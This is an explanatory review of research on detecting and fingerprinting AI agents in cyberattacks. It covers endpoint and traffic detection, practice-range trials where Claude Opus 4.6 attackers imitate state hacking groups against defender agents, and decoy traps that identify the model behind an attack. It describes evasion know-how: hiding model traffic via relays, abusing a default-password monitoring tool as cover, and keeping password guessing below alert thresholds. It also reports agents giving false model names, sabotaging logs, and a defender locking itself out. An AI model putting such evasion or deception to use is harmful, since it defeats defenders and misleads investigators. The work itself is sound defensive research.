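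Encryption hides the content of a program's requests to a model, but an observer on the network can still see the server's address, often its name, and the size and timing of the data. Canale and Soulis cite work on AgentPrint, which achieved an F1 score of 0.866 at identifying which agent had produced encrypted traffic. F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of cases found, and a perfect score is 1. They also cite a benchmark in which researchers identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy.

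To get these results, an observer must record the traffic between the agent and the model and have a classifier trained on similar traffic. A company can't record the agent's traffic to the model when the harness runs on the attacker's computer. Even when it can, the traffic shows which machine made the connection but not which program.

Records on the machine itself, called the endpoint, can fill that gap. Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a Windows tool that looks for AI agents employees are using without approval. It treats a program as a probable agent if the program has a connection to a known model service and has also started a shell, a program that runs text commands. It requires both because a chatbot contacts a model without acting on the machine, and ordinary software often starts shells.

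Canale and Soulis give a short argument for including the identity of the remote service. They describe what a defender can observe about a program *p* as a pair, (β(*p*), ι(*p*)). The first part, β, is behavior, such as which processes the program starts and when it connects. The second, ι, is identity, such as the names of the program and the services it contacts. Two programs with the same β but different ι are "behavioral twins". A detector that uses only β must give the same answer for both, so if only one twin is an agent, it will misclassify one of them.

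The test used one Windows laptop, 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, with five runs of each agent and workload. Three of the harmless workloads were copies of agent scripts that contacted an ordinary web service instead of a model provider.

| Detector | Agents found | Harmless workloads flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scripting program with a web connection and a shell | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
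| Any program with a web connection and a shell | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 |

Each figure is the number of items a detector flagged in most of the five runs. The two behavioral rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation.

Agent Detector's perfect score makes it look better than it is, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had corrected the tool after seeing some of the same test cases, and they scanned each agent within seconds of its start. In real use, the tool scans once an hour, and for many providers it can recognize a connection only during the one to five minutes that Windows stores the provider's name. In 40 scans at random times, it detected an intermittently active agent 15 times. The tool missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unlisted relay.

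Continuous monitoring should fix some of these problems. Canale and Soulis propose, but did not test, a rule that would raise an alert when a process looks up a model provider's address and then starts a shell. LAMEHUG would probably trigger this rule, because it requested commands from a model and then ran them. PROMPTFLUX might not, because a program can request new code and save it without starting a shell.

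The rule would also be better at identifying agents than at identifying attacks. On the laptop used for the tests, Agent Detector correctly found Claude Code, which was there for ordinary work. The rule's accuracy depends on the name or address of the model service, which is near the bottom of Bianco's pyramid, among the indicators that attackers can change easily. Employees have little reason to hide that address, but attackers do have a reason, and an unlisted relay was enough to hide it in the test.

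### Tools, notes, computing power and access

Tool use is the hardest need to hide from the defender, because the agent has to act on the company's machines. The trace would be a sequence in which each step depends on the last. For example, a server name found in a scan might reappear in a login attempt, and a failed login might lead to a different approach. This sequence should differ from a fixed script's because, as *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) explains, an agent can interpret what it finds and abandon a host that looks like a decoy, while a script may carry on.

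Human intruders adapt in the same way, though, and so do administrators looking for a fault. The visible sequence may also be shorter if the harness lets the model combine several steps into one script, because the logs could then contain one program instead of many separate commands.

The access checks that Irregular recommends looking for may come from human operators rather than the agent. In the September 2025 campaign, the model's output often included false claims of access, so human operators had to test whether the passwords were real. A trial without operators might therefore produce a different pattern of checks from a real campaign.

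An agent's notes leave a trace on the victim's machine only if the agent stores them there, and an attacker who runs the harness elsewhere can keep them all off it. PROMPTFLUX saved Gemini's replies in a temporary file. LAMEHUG saved system details in a text file, though its model did not use that file to plan its next step. Legitimate coding agents leave much more. Canale and Soulis found configuration folders and a project history for Claude Code, while their home-made agent left only a connection and a shell.

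An agent's use of computing power usually leaves traces with the supplier. Google thinks LAMEHUG used stolen access tokens for Hugging Face. If so, the tokens' owners might have noticed an unexplained rise in usage, although a busy new project can cause a similar rise. The victim would see traces only if the attacker used the victim's machines or cloud account, and an attacker with private hardware needs neither. Most trials can't test this prediction because the researchers supply the computing power.

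To keep its access, an agent has to leave a way back in. PROMPTFLUX was designed to save new versions of itself in the Startup folder, whose programs Windows runs when the user logs in. Many chat programs and updaters also start automatically, so defenders need to know which programs belong in that folder. This trace could help catch an intrusion, but conventional malware leaves it too, so it is almost no evidence that an agent was responsible. An agent that finishes its task in one session may not leave it.

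### The rhythm of an agent's commands

Some practitioners think agents also have recognizable timing. *Fingerprinting AI Attacks* (Ballmer, 2026) describes it as "machine-speed execution punctuated by irregular pauses". On this account, humans are slower, and scripts run at a steady speed.

The harness's wait for the model makes this plausible. Ignoring network delays, the gap between the end of one command and the start of the next is roughly

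gap = *d* + *n*/*r*

where *d* is the delay before the model starts to answer, *n* is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it writes, and *r* is the number it writes per second. Suppose *d* is one second and *r* is 50. A brief answer of 100 tokens gives a gap of three seconds, while 2,000 tokens of reasoning give a gap of 41 seconds. If the model requests several commands in one answer, the harness can run them back to back, which would produce a burst followed by a pause.

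But Ballmer's article gives no measurements. It draws on a podcast conversation, and its publisher, LimaCharlie, sells tools for monitoring this kind of activity. Human intruders also pause, as the security company Help AG points out, so pauses could help identify an agent only if their lengths, or what comes before them, differed from a human's.

The evidence from Canale and Soulis doesn't settle the question either. Most of their synthetic agents contacted a service with an invalid key every five seconds, so no model was composing answers, and the researchers had set the interval themselves. The studies of encrypted traffic show that timing carries information, but they measured traffic between an agent and its model, not the commands that reach a target. Canale and Soulis suggest looking at the link between the end of a model's answer and the next command, and leave timing-based detection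 to future work.

Even a real rhythm might not last. Faster models would shorten the pauses, and several agents working at once could fill each other's gaps. An attacker could also add delays, and benign agents may have the same rhythm anyway. (The time limits that harnesses put on commands are a separate clue, more useful for telling one harness from another.)

### Hypotheses for a trial

A trial could test most of these predictions by running the same task with the harness on the target machine and then on a separate one, alongside human testers, scripts and benign agents.

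| Hypothesis | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A model connection followed by a shell reveals an agent whose harness runs on the target | The rule fires in nearly every such run and rarely on software without a model | The rule misses short runs, or ordinary software often triggers it |
| An agent whose harness runs elsewhere leaves no model connection on the target's network | A full traffic recording contains no such connection | The agent contacts a model from the target anyway |
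| Agents adapt to what they find more than scripts do | The agent's next step changes when researchers change the result of the last one | The agent follows the same sequence whatever it finds |
| Agents check their access more consistently than humans do | Checks follow most of the agent's logins and fewer of the humans' | Humans check as often, or agents assume that access worked |
| Agents leave notes on the target | Working files appear there even when the harness runs elsewhere | Notes appear only in the harness's own storage |
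| Pauses between commands come from waiting for the model | Gaps in the target's log match response times in the harness's log | Gaps mostly reflect slow commands or network delays |
| The rhythm distinguishes agents from humans and scripts | A rule set on one group of runs works on new models and tasks | The groups overlap, or the difference disappears with a faster model |

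## What defenders saw when agents attacked practice networks

Two related trials from 2026 begin to test these predictions. In both, a defender agent watched a practice network while a cyber agent attacked it. The researchers recorded when the defender noticed the attack and how far the attacker got.

### Twenty attacks on two networks

The larger trial consisted of 20 attacks. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, pose as five real hacking groups. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled group that pursues its targets over a long time.) APT28, APT29 and Sandworm belong to Russian intelligence services, APT41 is a Chinese state-sponsored group, and Lazarus works for North Korea. For each group, the researchers wrote a prompt of about 3,000 to 4,000 tokens describing its aims and habits,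 based on its ATT&CK page.

The agents attacked two ranges. The enterprise range imitates a technology company with about 20 machines. The military range imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 machines behind separate sets of firewalls. Both ranges ran Wazuh, which collects logs and raises alerts, and Velociraptor, which lets administrators inspect machines and run commands on them from one place. The defender agent used either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model made by Alias Robotics. That company also led the study and built the harness for the attacker and defender agents.

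The defender started 30 minutes early, with administrator passwords and a warning that an attack was coming. The attacker then had about five and a half hours. The table shows how many machines each attacker fully controlled by the end, and how long the defender took to notice the attack.

| Group imitated | Enterprise, Opus 4.6 defending | Enterprise, alias2-mini defending | Military, Opus 4.6 defending | Military, alias2-mini defending |
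|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 machines, 30 min | 12 machines, 8 min | 0 machines, 90 min | 0 machines, no time given |
| APT29 | 3 machines, 121 min | 6 machines, 35 min | 0 machines, 35 min | 0 machines, 16 min |
| APT41 | 4 machines, 21 min | 11 machines, never | 0 machines, 23 min | 0 machines, never |
| Sandworm | 2 machines, 49 min | 10 machines, 120 min | 0 machines, 10 min | 2 machines, no time given |
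| Lazarus | 8 machines, never | 10 machines, never | 0 machines, 14 min | 0 machines, no time given |

Balassone and colleagues define a compromise as control of the whole Windows domain or of at least three machines. They report that the attacker won all ten enterprise runs and none of the military ones, and they call this pattern binary. However, one of the enterprise wins was by a Sandworm agent that took only two machines, so by the three-machine test nine of the ten enterprise attacks succeeded and none of the military ones did. Another Sandworm agent took two machines on the military range after the defender's session had ended, which they counted as a successful defense. One other military run was a draw because the attack crashed the range's console.

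The difference is still large, but the defenders probably deserve little credit for it. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, had already attacked the same two ranges with the same model and no defender. On the military range, the model took only three of 15 machines in a session of just over four hours, and full control took about 48 hours over several sessions. An attacker with five and a half hours was therefore unlikely to get far there, even without a defender.

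The defenders' contribution is easier to judge on the enterprise range. With no defender, the attacker took 11 machines in a little over four hours in its best session. In the later trial, attackers took an average of 9.8 machines against alias2-mini and 4.6 against Opus 4.6. The smaller model therefore made little visible difference, while the larger one roughly halved the number of machines taken.

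Balassone and colleagues conclude that the layout of the network was the "sole determinant" of who won. Comparing two ranges can't establish this, because they differ in more than layout. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attributed a failed attack on the military range to strong passwords and limits on repeated logins. The enterprise range had default passwords on its firewalls and monitoring tools. Researchers would have to change the layout and the passwords separately to learn which mattered more.

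### How soon the defenders noticed

Thirteen of the 20 runs have a detection time. The times range from eight minutes to about two hours, with a median of 30 minutes. That median excludes the attacks nobody noticed. Counting those as longer than any recorded time raises it to 35 minutes.

The number of undetected attacks is uncertain. Balassone and colleagues write that three attackers were never detected, but their table lists four. Another three runs have no detection time, which they attribute to the console crash, the defender's early finish and a stalemate. A stalemate does not explain a missing time, since the agent in that run scanned the network and guessed passwords like the others. More than four attacks may therefore have gone undetected. Opus 4.6 detected nine of its ten attackers, while alias2-mini detected four of the seven with a result.

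Scanning and password guessing seem to have been the usual triggers for detection, and Wazuh has ready-made alerts for both. The evidence is limited, though, because only six of the 13 entries in the table name scanning, password guessing or unusual logins. The other seven mostly name what raised the alarm, such as "Wazuh alerts" or "monitoring script", not the behavior that set it off.

These times also say as much about the defender's attention as about the attack's visibility. In one military run, the attacker made more than 80,000 password guesses and alias2-mini never noticed. The earlier trial by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, which ran four attacks against defender agents on these ranges, shows the gap between an alert and a detection more clearly:

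| Range and defender | Attack first noticed | Attack contained | Machines lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise, Opus 4.6 | After about 2 hours | Never | 6 |
| Enterprise, alias2-mini | After about 20 minutes | Never | 11 |
| Military, Opus 4.6 | After 32 minutes | 16 minutes later | 0 |
| Military, alias2-mini | Never | Never | 0 |

In the military run with Opus 4.6 defending, Wazuh had raised 4,157 alerts by the time the defender identified the attack. That is about 130 a minute. Anyone reading the alerts as they arrived could have noticed the attack much sooner. (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that alias2-mini noticed the enterprise attack ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but 20 minutes against two hours is six times faster.)

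Real defenders would usually have a harder job, because nobody warns them half an hour in advance and their networks are busier. These ranges seem to have had no active users, since some agents sent phishing emails that nobody was there to open. On such a quiet network, a thousand failed logins are almost certainly an attack. Balassone and colleagues also measured how soon the defender noticed an attack but not how often it raised a false alarm, so the trial does not show how many wasted investigations would accompany these detection times.

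The attackers were unusually noisy, even when told to be quiet. The prompt for APT29 describes "ultra-stealth" operations that last months or years, yet APT29 was the only one of the five groups that defenders noticed in all four of its runs. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their agent to work slowly and blend in with normal traffic, but it still set off thousands of alerts. They warn that their results therefore probably overestimate how well the defenders would detect a real attacker.

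One reason may be that the agents, like those on AISI's range The Last Ones, lost nothing by being noticed. A human intruder who sets off an alarm may lose months of work or reveal who sent them. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, point out that no current benchmark measures how an agent weighs success against the risk of being identified.

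Two other habits might help defenders. Agents that ran out of options on the military range began scanning the same systems repeatedly, hours before the session ended. And in sessions longer than eight hours, the harness of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had to summarize the agent's history to fit the model's text limit. The summaries left out passwords and scan results, so the agent repeated scans and attacks it had already completed. This repetition would leave a fairly distinctive record, but better note-keeping reduced the problem, so the trace may not last.

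### Why early warning did not save the network

In the trial by Balassone and colleagues, defenders who noticed an attack sooner did not lose fewer machines. The fastest detection, after eight minutes, came in the run with the heaviest losses, where the attacker took all 12 machines, including the defender's own. Across the enterprise range, defenders lost an average of seven machines in the four attacks they noticed within 35 minutes, and an average of five in the three they noticed later.

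Detecting an attack late may still have been better than never detecting it. Defenders lost an average of 9.7 machines in the three enterprise attacks they never detected, compared with 6.1 in the seven they did. Both defender models lost more machines on average when they missed the attack, but with so few runs the difference could easily be due to chance.

Early detection helped so little because the defender still has to find out how the attacker is getting in and close that route. In the earlier trial's enterprise run with alias2-mini, the defender spotted suspicious connections and blocked them on two machines. But it did not change the default passwords on the monitoring tools, which were the attacker's main route. Four hours in, it changed the remote login settings on its own machine and locked itself out. The attacker ended up with 11 machines, the same number as with no defender.

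Changing default passwords before the attack appears to have made much more difference. Balassone and colleagues call it the most effective defensive action in all 20 runs. Unlike an alert, which is useless until somebody acts on it, a changed password works even when the defender isn't paying attention. In two enterprise runs, against the APT29 and Sandworm agents, Opus 4.6 used its half-hour head start to change the Windows domain passwords. Those attackers finished with three and two machines, the smallest totals on that range.

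The evidence for this is only suggestive. The defenders decided whether to change passwords, and alias2-mini generally didn't, which was its main failing. Most runs with changed passwords therefore had the more capable defender, which may also have done other things better. A trial could settle the question by changing the passwords in a randomly chosen half of the runs before either agent starts.

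Which passwords the defender changes also matters. In their general conclusion, Balassone and colleagues credit new passwords on the security tools, but in their accounts of the APT29 and Sandworm runs they mention new passwords for the Windows domain. In the earlier trial, the defender, Opus 4.6, reset every domain password but left the factory password on the security tool Wazuh. The attacker logged in to Wazuh, searched the stored logs and found the defender's password-changing commands, which included a new administrator password in plain text. The new passwords still slowed the attack, which took about 12 hours instead of four.

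In a trial, the system that records the attack should be out of the attacker's reach, or at least have its own strong passwords. Otherwise an agent can read or alter the evidence. In one run, the APT41 agent sabotaged a Wazuh configuration file, which could have removed the records the researchers wanted.

The other experiments in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also suggest that preparation works better than detection. On a separate open-source platform, a single defender agent with full access to every machine tightened security across the network within minutes. Attackers had previously captured all six targets on a small network and 20 of 30 on a larger one, but they captured none after the changes. A defender placed on just one machine helped much less, and the attacker still captured four of the six targets on the small network.

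However, these defenders had no employees who needed to use the servers. On the larger network, they set the firewalls to refuse connections by default, which made every server unreachable and would have stopped a real company from operating.

### The defender's own tool as cover

Without being asked to, the attacker logged in to the monitoring tool Velociraptor with its default password and used it to control other machines in eight of the ten enterprise runs. Those runs included agents imitating each of the five groups. (Balassone and colleagues say in one passage that all ten attackers did this, but they give the figure as eight everywhere else.) In the earlier trial, the attacker misused monitoring tools in three of four runs.

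A tool like Velociraptor is useful to an intruder because it already has permission to run commands on every machine it manages. An attacker who moves from the web server to the payroll server normally makes a new connection, which a network monitor might flag. With the management tool, the command travels over a connection that administrators use every day, so it looks like ordinary maintenance to the monitor. The clearest example is the Lazarus agent that took control of the whole domain in 84 minutes without Opus 4.6 detecting it.

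But the takeover should leave traces elsewhere. The tool can record who logged in and from where, and each managed machine can record which program started a command. An administrator who signs in from an unfamiliar address and then runs commands on eight servers would be worth an alert. Neither trial tested such an alert, and its false-alarm rate would depend on how often real administrators do the same thing.

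It is unclear how far this finding extends beyond the range. If the ten runs were independent, the eight takeovers put a 95% lower bound of about 49% on how often this agent takes over the tool on this range, but they don't show how often it would do so elsewhere. The range's designers had left a default password on a tool that controls the whole network, and an agent that tries default passwords will find it. The planted configuration file in the payroll example creates the same problem.

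The takeover was probably not new to defenders, although Balassone and colleagues present it as new behavior that appears in no group's profile, a claim their own data contradict. They label two of the APT41 runs with ATT&CK's Software Deployment Tools entry, one of them for Velociraptor itself, and their appendix lists the same entry among the techniques that Sandworm is known to use. The appendix marks it as absent from the Sandworm runs, even though they write in the main text that agents imitating every group took over Velociraptor. The trial adds evidence of how readily one model arrived at this behavior, whichever group it was imitating.

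### The same opening moves

Balassone and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether defenders could tell the five groups apart. Investigators often use a known group's habits to link it to an intrusion, and governments may rely on such links when they impose sanctions or bring charges. If an AI agent can copy those habits, or if all agents behave alike, the links become less reliable.

The 20 attacks generally began with the same three ATT&CK techniques, which were Active Scanning and Network Service Discovery (ways of finding out what is on a network) and Brute Force (password guessing). The researchers report that all 20 did so "without exception", but their data do not support this. Their list of all eight techniques observed for the APT29 agent that faced alias2-mini on the military range does not include Active Scanning.

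Readers can't confirm the claim from the appendix either. It combines the four runs for each group, so it doesn't show what happened in every run. It also includes only techniques already associated with the group, which leaves out Network Service Discovery for APT28 and Active Scanning for Lazarus, though the agents may well have used them.

The similarity also has fairly ordinary explanations. Every attacker on a given range started from the same place, with the same tools and the same instructions about its goal, and knew almost nothing about the network. Any intruder who knows so little has to look around first. The harness also gave every agent the same basic prompt, whichever of the five groups it was imitating, and that prompt set out the phases of an attack, starting with reconnaissance. Several of the real groups are known for deceiving employees with emails, but the agents couldn't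 do this because the ranges had no employees.

The claim that the groups became distinguishable later in the attack is weaker still. The researchers single out one behavior for each of three groups: APT28 agents logged in with stolen password hashes, APT29 agents requested password data from the server that manages the domain, and APT41 agents intercepted logins on Linux machines. But their tables show that agents imitating other groups also did each of these things. Sandworm agents did the first two, for example, and an APT28 agent did the third. A defender who saw one of these behaviors could not safely infer which group the agent was imitating.

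The figure that Balassone and colleagues use to show that the imitations were good has a similar problem. For each agent, they calculated what share of the techniques it used on the enterprise range appears in the real group's ATT&CK profile. The shares run from 55% for Lazarus (21 of 38 techniques) to 80% for APT29 (33 of 41). Balassone and colleagues argue that an individual with the right model could therefore pass for a state's hackers.

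But a high share is evidence of imitation only if the agent matches its own group better than it matches the others, and the study does not report that comparison. The appendix lists at least a dozen techniques under all five groups, including running PowerShell commands, logging in over remote connections and finding passwords in files. An agent that used only those techniques would match every group perfectly without imitating any of them. Scoring each agent against all five profiles would be a simple check. If the APT28 agent scored as well against the Lazarus profile as against its own, the figure would mostly measure how similar the profiles are.

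The labeling method may have made the attacks look more alike than they were. The same language model drafted the report on each run, including the ATT&CK labels, and a person then checked the draft against the raw logs. A reviewer may overlook a missing label more easily than a wrong one. If the model tends to pick out scanning and password guessing, those techniques will appear in nearly every report. Having a second person label a few runs without seeing the draft would show how large this effect is.

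All 20 attacks also used one model, Opus 4.6, in one harness. Balassone and colleagues describe an early check with a different harness and laboratory, which reproduced distinctive behavior for two of the five groups, APT28 and APT29. This gives some reassurance about the harness but none about other models, so the trial may well have measured the behavior of Opus 4.6 rather than that of agents in general.

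### Convergence and variation

These results seem to conflict with the forecast by Mittelsteadt and colleagues that agents will vary too much to have lasting signatures. They argue that conventional malware follows the same steps on every machine it infects and human attackers settle into habits, but an agent might adapt like a person while working at the scale of a program, and never repeat itself often enough for defenders to learn a pattern.

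In the trials, agents with five different personalities kept making the same opening moves, and many of them then misused the same tool. Whether this contradicts the forecast depends on whether the attacker's tools, techniques or strategy have to stay the same, because the evidence is different for each.

Attackers' tools vary the most. The clearest case is a real intrusion in May 2026. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes about a dozen AI agents writing malware inside a customer's network and testing it against three security products. The agents produced nearly 80 modules, and the attacker later used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware. Defenders could not have kept up by adding a rule for each file. Yet Sophos says the "tradecraft itself wasn't new", which suggests the attacker's methods changed much less than the code did.

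The earlier trial suggests that agents make new tools when their usual methods fail. The agent wrote none in either run on the enterprise range, where default passwords let it through, but two in each run on the military range, where its usual methods failed. These are only four runs, but the pattern makes sense because an agent has no reason to write a new program while the standard one works. If the pattern holds, trials on weakly defended networks will make agents' tools look more stable than they would be against a good defender.

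Techniques varied less. Scanning, password guessing and the use of valid accounts appeared repeatedly, and evidence from real misuse offers some support for this pattern. Guru and colleagues found that the most common techniques among the 832 banned accounts changed little between the first and second halves of the year they studied. But most of that activity was preparation, such as writing malware, and only 54 of the accounts used the model to move between machines inside a network, so the activity is only loosely comparable to a live intrusion.

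Attackers can also use the same technique without leaving the same signature. The Brute Force technique covers any amount of password guessing against any service. In the earlier trial, one attacker made more than 6,000 guesses against SSH, a common remote login service. Another made only about 65 against SSH because it directed thousands of guesses at email and web logins. A rule that raised an alert after 100 failed SSH logins would catch the first attacker and miss the second. To catch both, defenders would need a rule that counted failed logins across all the services together.

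The forecast is hardest to judge on strategy. The agents repeatedly made the strategic choice to take over the management tool. Guru and colleagues likewise found that the most dangerous campaign in their data stood out for how an agent linked ordinary techniques. A sequence such as a scan, a run of failed logins, a successful login to a management tool and then commands on many machines could therefore reveal more than any single step. But that sequence depended on a default password. On a network without one, the same agent would have to do something else, and these trials do not show whether 20 agents would all choose the same alternative.

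The trials therefore count against the strong version of the forecast for present-day agents that make no serious effort to hide. Defenders would have had plenty to notice even with new code in every attack. The trials are a much weaker test of Mittelsteadt and colleagues' main worry, agents that deliberately vary their behavior and keep each action below the level that raises an alarm. Telling Opus 4.6 to be stealthy did not produce such an agent, but newer models, or attackers who train an agent to avoid detection, might do better.

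Convergence also has different consequences for different defenders. For an investigator trying to work out which country sent an agent, it is bad news if five imitations look the same. For a company that only wants to stop the attack, it is good news, because one set of rules could cover all five. Like the backup-account rule, though, such rules would catch an attack without showing that an agent carried it out. (Finer details may still identify the model or harness.)

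The forecast should be tested under harder conditions than these trials used. Researchers could run several models against the same practice networks, end a run whenever the defender correctly identifies the attack, and compare the tools, techniques and sequences that recur. Ending runs this way would give agents a reason to avoid detection. If their behavior then became more varied, defenders would learn which traces disappear first.

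Some useful comparisons may not need new attacks. In ten of the 20 runs, Opus 4.6 was both attacker and defender, in the same harness and on the same network. The defender was doing legitimate work, and the earlier trial shows that Wazuh can record a defender's commands as well as an attacker's. If the logs from those ten runs still exist, researchers could test whether a proposed rule flags the attacker without flagging the defender.

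## Identifying the model and software behind an attack

Balassone and colleagues found that attacks imitating five hacking groups looked much alike, but the same model and harness carried out all of them. Two models might both scan a network and guess passwords, but word their commands or react to errors differently. Fingerprinting uses such differences to infer which model or harness produced a set of traces.

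A defender who can identify the model or harness behind an attack can track it across attacks and test defenses against the software attackers use. The fingerprint does not identify the person responsible, because thousands of people may be running the same model in the same harness.

Investigators can sometimes identify the model and software behind an attack because the attacker is careless. *Say Shibboleth* describes a campaign in which researchers at Palo Alto Networks identified a DeepSeek model and the harness Hermes Agent from session logs and configuration files that the attacker had accidentally exposed. Normally a defender sees only the requests that reach the target and the commands the agent runs there, and can't read the agent's reasoning or question its model.

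### Recognizing a model by its commands

Shell commands are the most widely available evidence, because an agent that gets into a machine usually has to run some. In *Trace*, Ediga and Chattopadhyay (May 2026) used the commands that attacking agents ran on a honeypot to infer each agent's model family. According to *Say Shibboleth*, their method identified the right family in 98% of sessions in a test among seven models. A random guess would be right about 14% of the time.

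The score is excellent, but the test conditions were easy. The test included only one model from each family, so it can't show whether the method recognizes a family or just one member of it. Every session also used the same unchanging scenario, which was similar to a hacking competition puzzle. The classifier may have learned how each model solves that puzzle, which would be much less useful on another network.

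Research on agents that browse websites suggests that this is a serious concern. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify 14 models from their clicks, scrolling and timing. On Wikipedia, its average F1 score was 0.75 to 0.79 when they trained and tested it on the same set of questions. The score fell to between 0.41 and 0.50 when they tested it on a different set on the same website. Training on both sets raised it to between 0.77 and 0.81.

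Shell commands may be more reliable than clicks when the task or network changes. But a defender who wants to use them should probably train on many tasks and networks, and should not expect 98%.

### How much one answer reveals

Some of an attacker's actions reveal much more than others about the model and software behind the attack. Every agent that visits a web page sends nearly the same request, but two agents that have to invent an employee to fill in a registration form will probably invent different ones.

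*Say Shibboleth* puts a number on this. The researchers call any point where the attacker must supply some input a gate, and they call a particular combination of model and harness a configuration. Each configuration has its own probabilities of giving each possible answer at a gate. The total variation distance between two configurations, *P* and *Q*, is half the sum of the differences between those probabilities:

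TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

The distance is 0 if both configurations answer the same way and 1 if their answers never overlap. The discriminative power of a gate is the average distance over all pairs of different configurations.

Suppose a decoy requires visitors to give a reason for wanting access. One agent mentions scheduled maintenance 90% of the time, and another 20% of the time. The total variation (TV) distance between them is ½ × (|0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8|) = 0.7. If the two agents are equally common, the defender does best by guessing the first agent when the answer mentions maintenance and the second otherwise. This rule is right on 90% of the first agent's visits and 80% of the second's, or 85% overall. In general, the best single guess between two equally common configurations is right with probability (1 + TV)/2.

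Collecting more answers from the same agent improves the defender's accuracy if the answers are independent. Three independent answers would raise it from 85% to about 93%. But agents often reuse their work. In one recorded run, Kimi K3 wrote several documents to get the keys for one site, then submitted the same documents for a second site with only the name changed. The repeated documents gave the defender almost no new evidence about their author.

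The calculation also assumes that the two agents are equally common. If the second agent carried out 95% of attacks, the defender should guess that agent even when an answer mentions maintenance.

An average can also hide a pair of models that the gate cannot tell apart. If two of three models always answer identically and the third always answers differently from them, the gate's discriminative power is still 0.67.

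The researchers could not calculate discriminative power directly, so they had AI agents estimate it. An agent running Claude Opus 5 designed a decoy, other agents attacked it, and a judge agent tried to match the attack records to the configurations that had produced them. The design agent then revised the decoy and repeated the process. The attackers were the five models that had been hardest to identify, all from the panel of 15 that the researchers used in their final tests. The decoys may therefore work less well against models that had no part in their design.

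### Decoys that require an answer

The decoys are called shibboleth traps, after the biblical story in which people gave themselves away by how they pronounced a word. Each trap offers something an attacker wants and in return requires input that reveals information about the attacker.

One of them imitates a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI agents to outside tools. The server appears to hold keys and passwords for a group of electrical substations. It opens a session only if the visitor states which model it is using. To get the keys, the visitor must then write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. These demands are fairly believable because many companies require a written record before they release credentials.

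A second decoy poses as a company's change desk and communicates through A2A, a protocol that agents use to exchange messages. It also collects a name and some prose. The third imitates a machine that visitors reach through SSH. It requests a name but no prose, and it records every command the visitor runs.

Defenders had previously tried to get the same information through prompt injection, planting instructions for the agent in the text it reads. In a side experiment, the MCP decoy obtained the agent's real model name in 14 of 15 runs, while a well-known prompt injection failed in all 30 of its runs, and the agents recognized it as an attempt to manipulate them.

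#### Declared names

Across the three decoys, agents gave their model's true name in 89% of runs and at least one false name in 32%. The false names were often those of well-known older models. On the MCP decoy, 13 of the 15 models identified themselves at least once as a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One agent running Grok 4.6 tried to open a session 123 times under 41 different names and gave its real name only once.

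The researchers handle this by taking the first name that has the right format, refers to an actual model, and is not on a list of common fakes. In the Grok run, this rule skips the opening claim to be GPT-4o and picks the real name, which came next. Across all runs, the rule is correct 89% of the time, compared with 76% for accepting the first name given.

#### Writing style

Models also differ in writing style, which the researchers call a model's accent. Their classifier splits everything the agent wrote into overlapping fragments of two to five characters. The word "rollback", for example, contains "ro", "rol", "roll" and "ollb". The classifier turns each text into a list of weighted fragment counts, with lower weights for fragments that appear in almost every text. The average of these lists over one attack is the attack's fingerprint, *f*.

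For each known model, the researchers average the fingerprints of several attacks to make a template, *T*. They also calculate μ, the average of all the known fingerprints, and subtract it from both *f* and *T*. This removes the wording that all the models share because they were writing the same kinds of document. The classifier then picks the model with the highest value of

cos(*f* − μ, *T* − μ)

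This number is 1 if the attack's wording differs from the average in exactly the same way as the model's template does, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The researchers can add a new model using only a few of its attacks, without retraining anything. The more complicated methods they tried were no better on familiar models and worse on new ones.

#### Results with 15 models

The main evaluation covered 15 models and seven tasks. The researchers also trained the classifier without one task or one harness, then tested it on the one they had left out.

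| Evidence used to name the model | MCP decoy | A2A decoy | SSH decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Writing style | 45% | 54% | Not collected |
| Writing style, unfamiliar task | 36% | 54% | Not collected |
| Writing style, unfamiliar harness | 41% | 51% | Not collected |
| Name first, style if no valid name | 90–91% | 92% | Not collected |

A random guess among 15 models would be right 7% of the time, so style does help identify the model. But the combined accuracy of 90% to 92% comes almost entirely from agents stating their names, since adding style to the declared name raised accuracy by only two or three percentage points.

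Style helps most with models that are less likely to identify themselves, such as Hy3, for which it raised accuracy from 69% to 79%. The classifier's accuracy from style alone varied widely between models, with 81% for Grok 4.6 and 21% for GLM-5.3. A defender might do better to use style to make a shortlist, since the right model was among the top three candidates in 54% to 78% of runs, depending on the decoy and the test.

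These methods need a decoy because an intruder on the payroll company's file server has no reason to write a risk assessment. The company would have mainly commands and logins to work with. The researchers could use the SSH decoy's command records to test Ediga and Chattopadhyay's approach on 15 models and seven tasks, but they have not yet analyzed those records.

### Agents that give a false name

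An attacker who knows about these decoys could tell the agent to lie. The researchers tested this on the A2A decoy with six models and one task. They instructed each agent never to reveal its model and to give a particular false name when asked.

The agents mostly followed the instruction. The declared name was correct in 95% of runs without it and 8% of runs with it. Accuracy from writing style hardly changed, falling from 81% to 77%. The combined method's accuracy also fell to 8%, because it used style only when there was no valid name.

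The researchers suggest accepting a declared name only if it belongs to a model for which they have a style template. This raised accuracy against lying agents from 8% to 79%, but the test exaggerated the benefit because all the false names belonged to models outside the panel of 15, so the rule rejected them automatically. A false name from inside the panel would have passed. The defender could also check whether the declared name matches the agent's style, but identification by style was wrong about half the time in the main evaluation, so this check would cast doubt on many honest agents.

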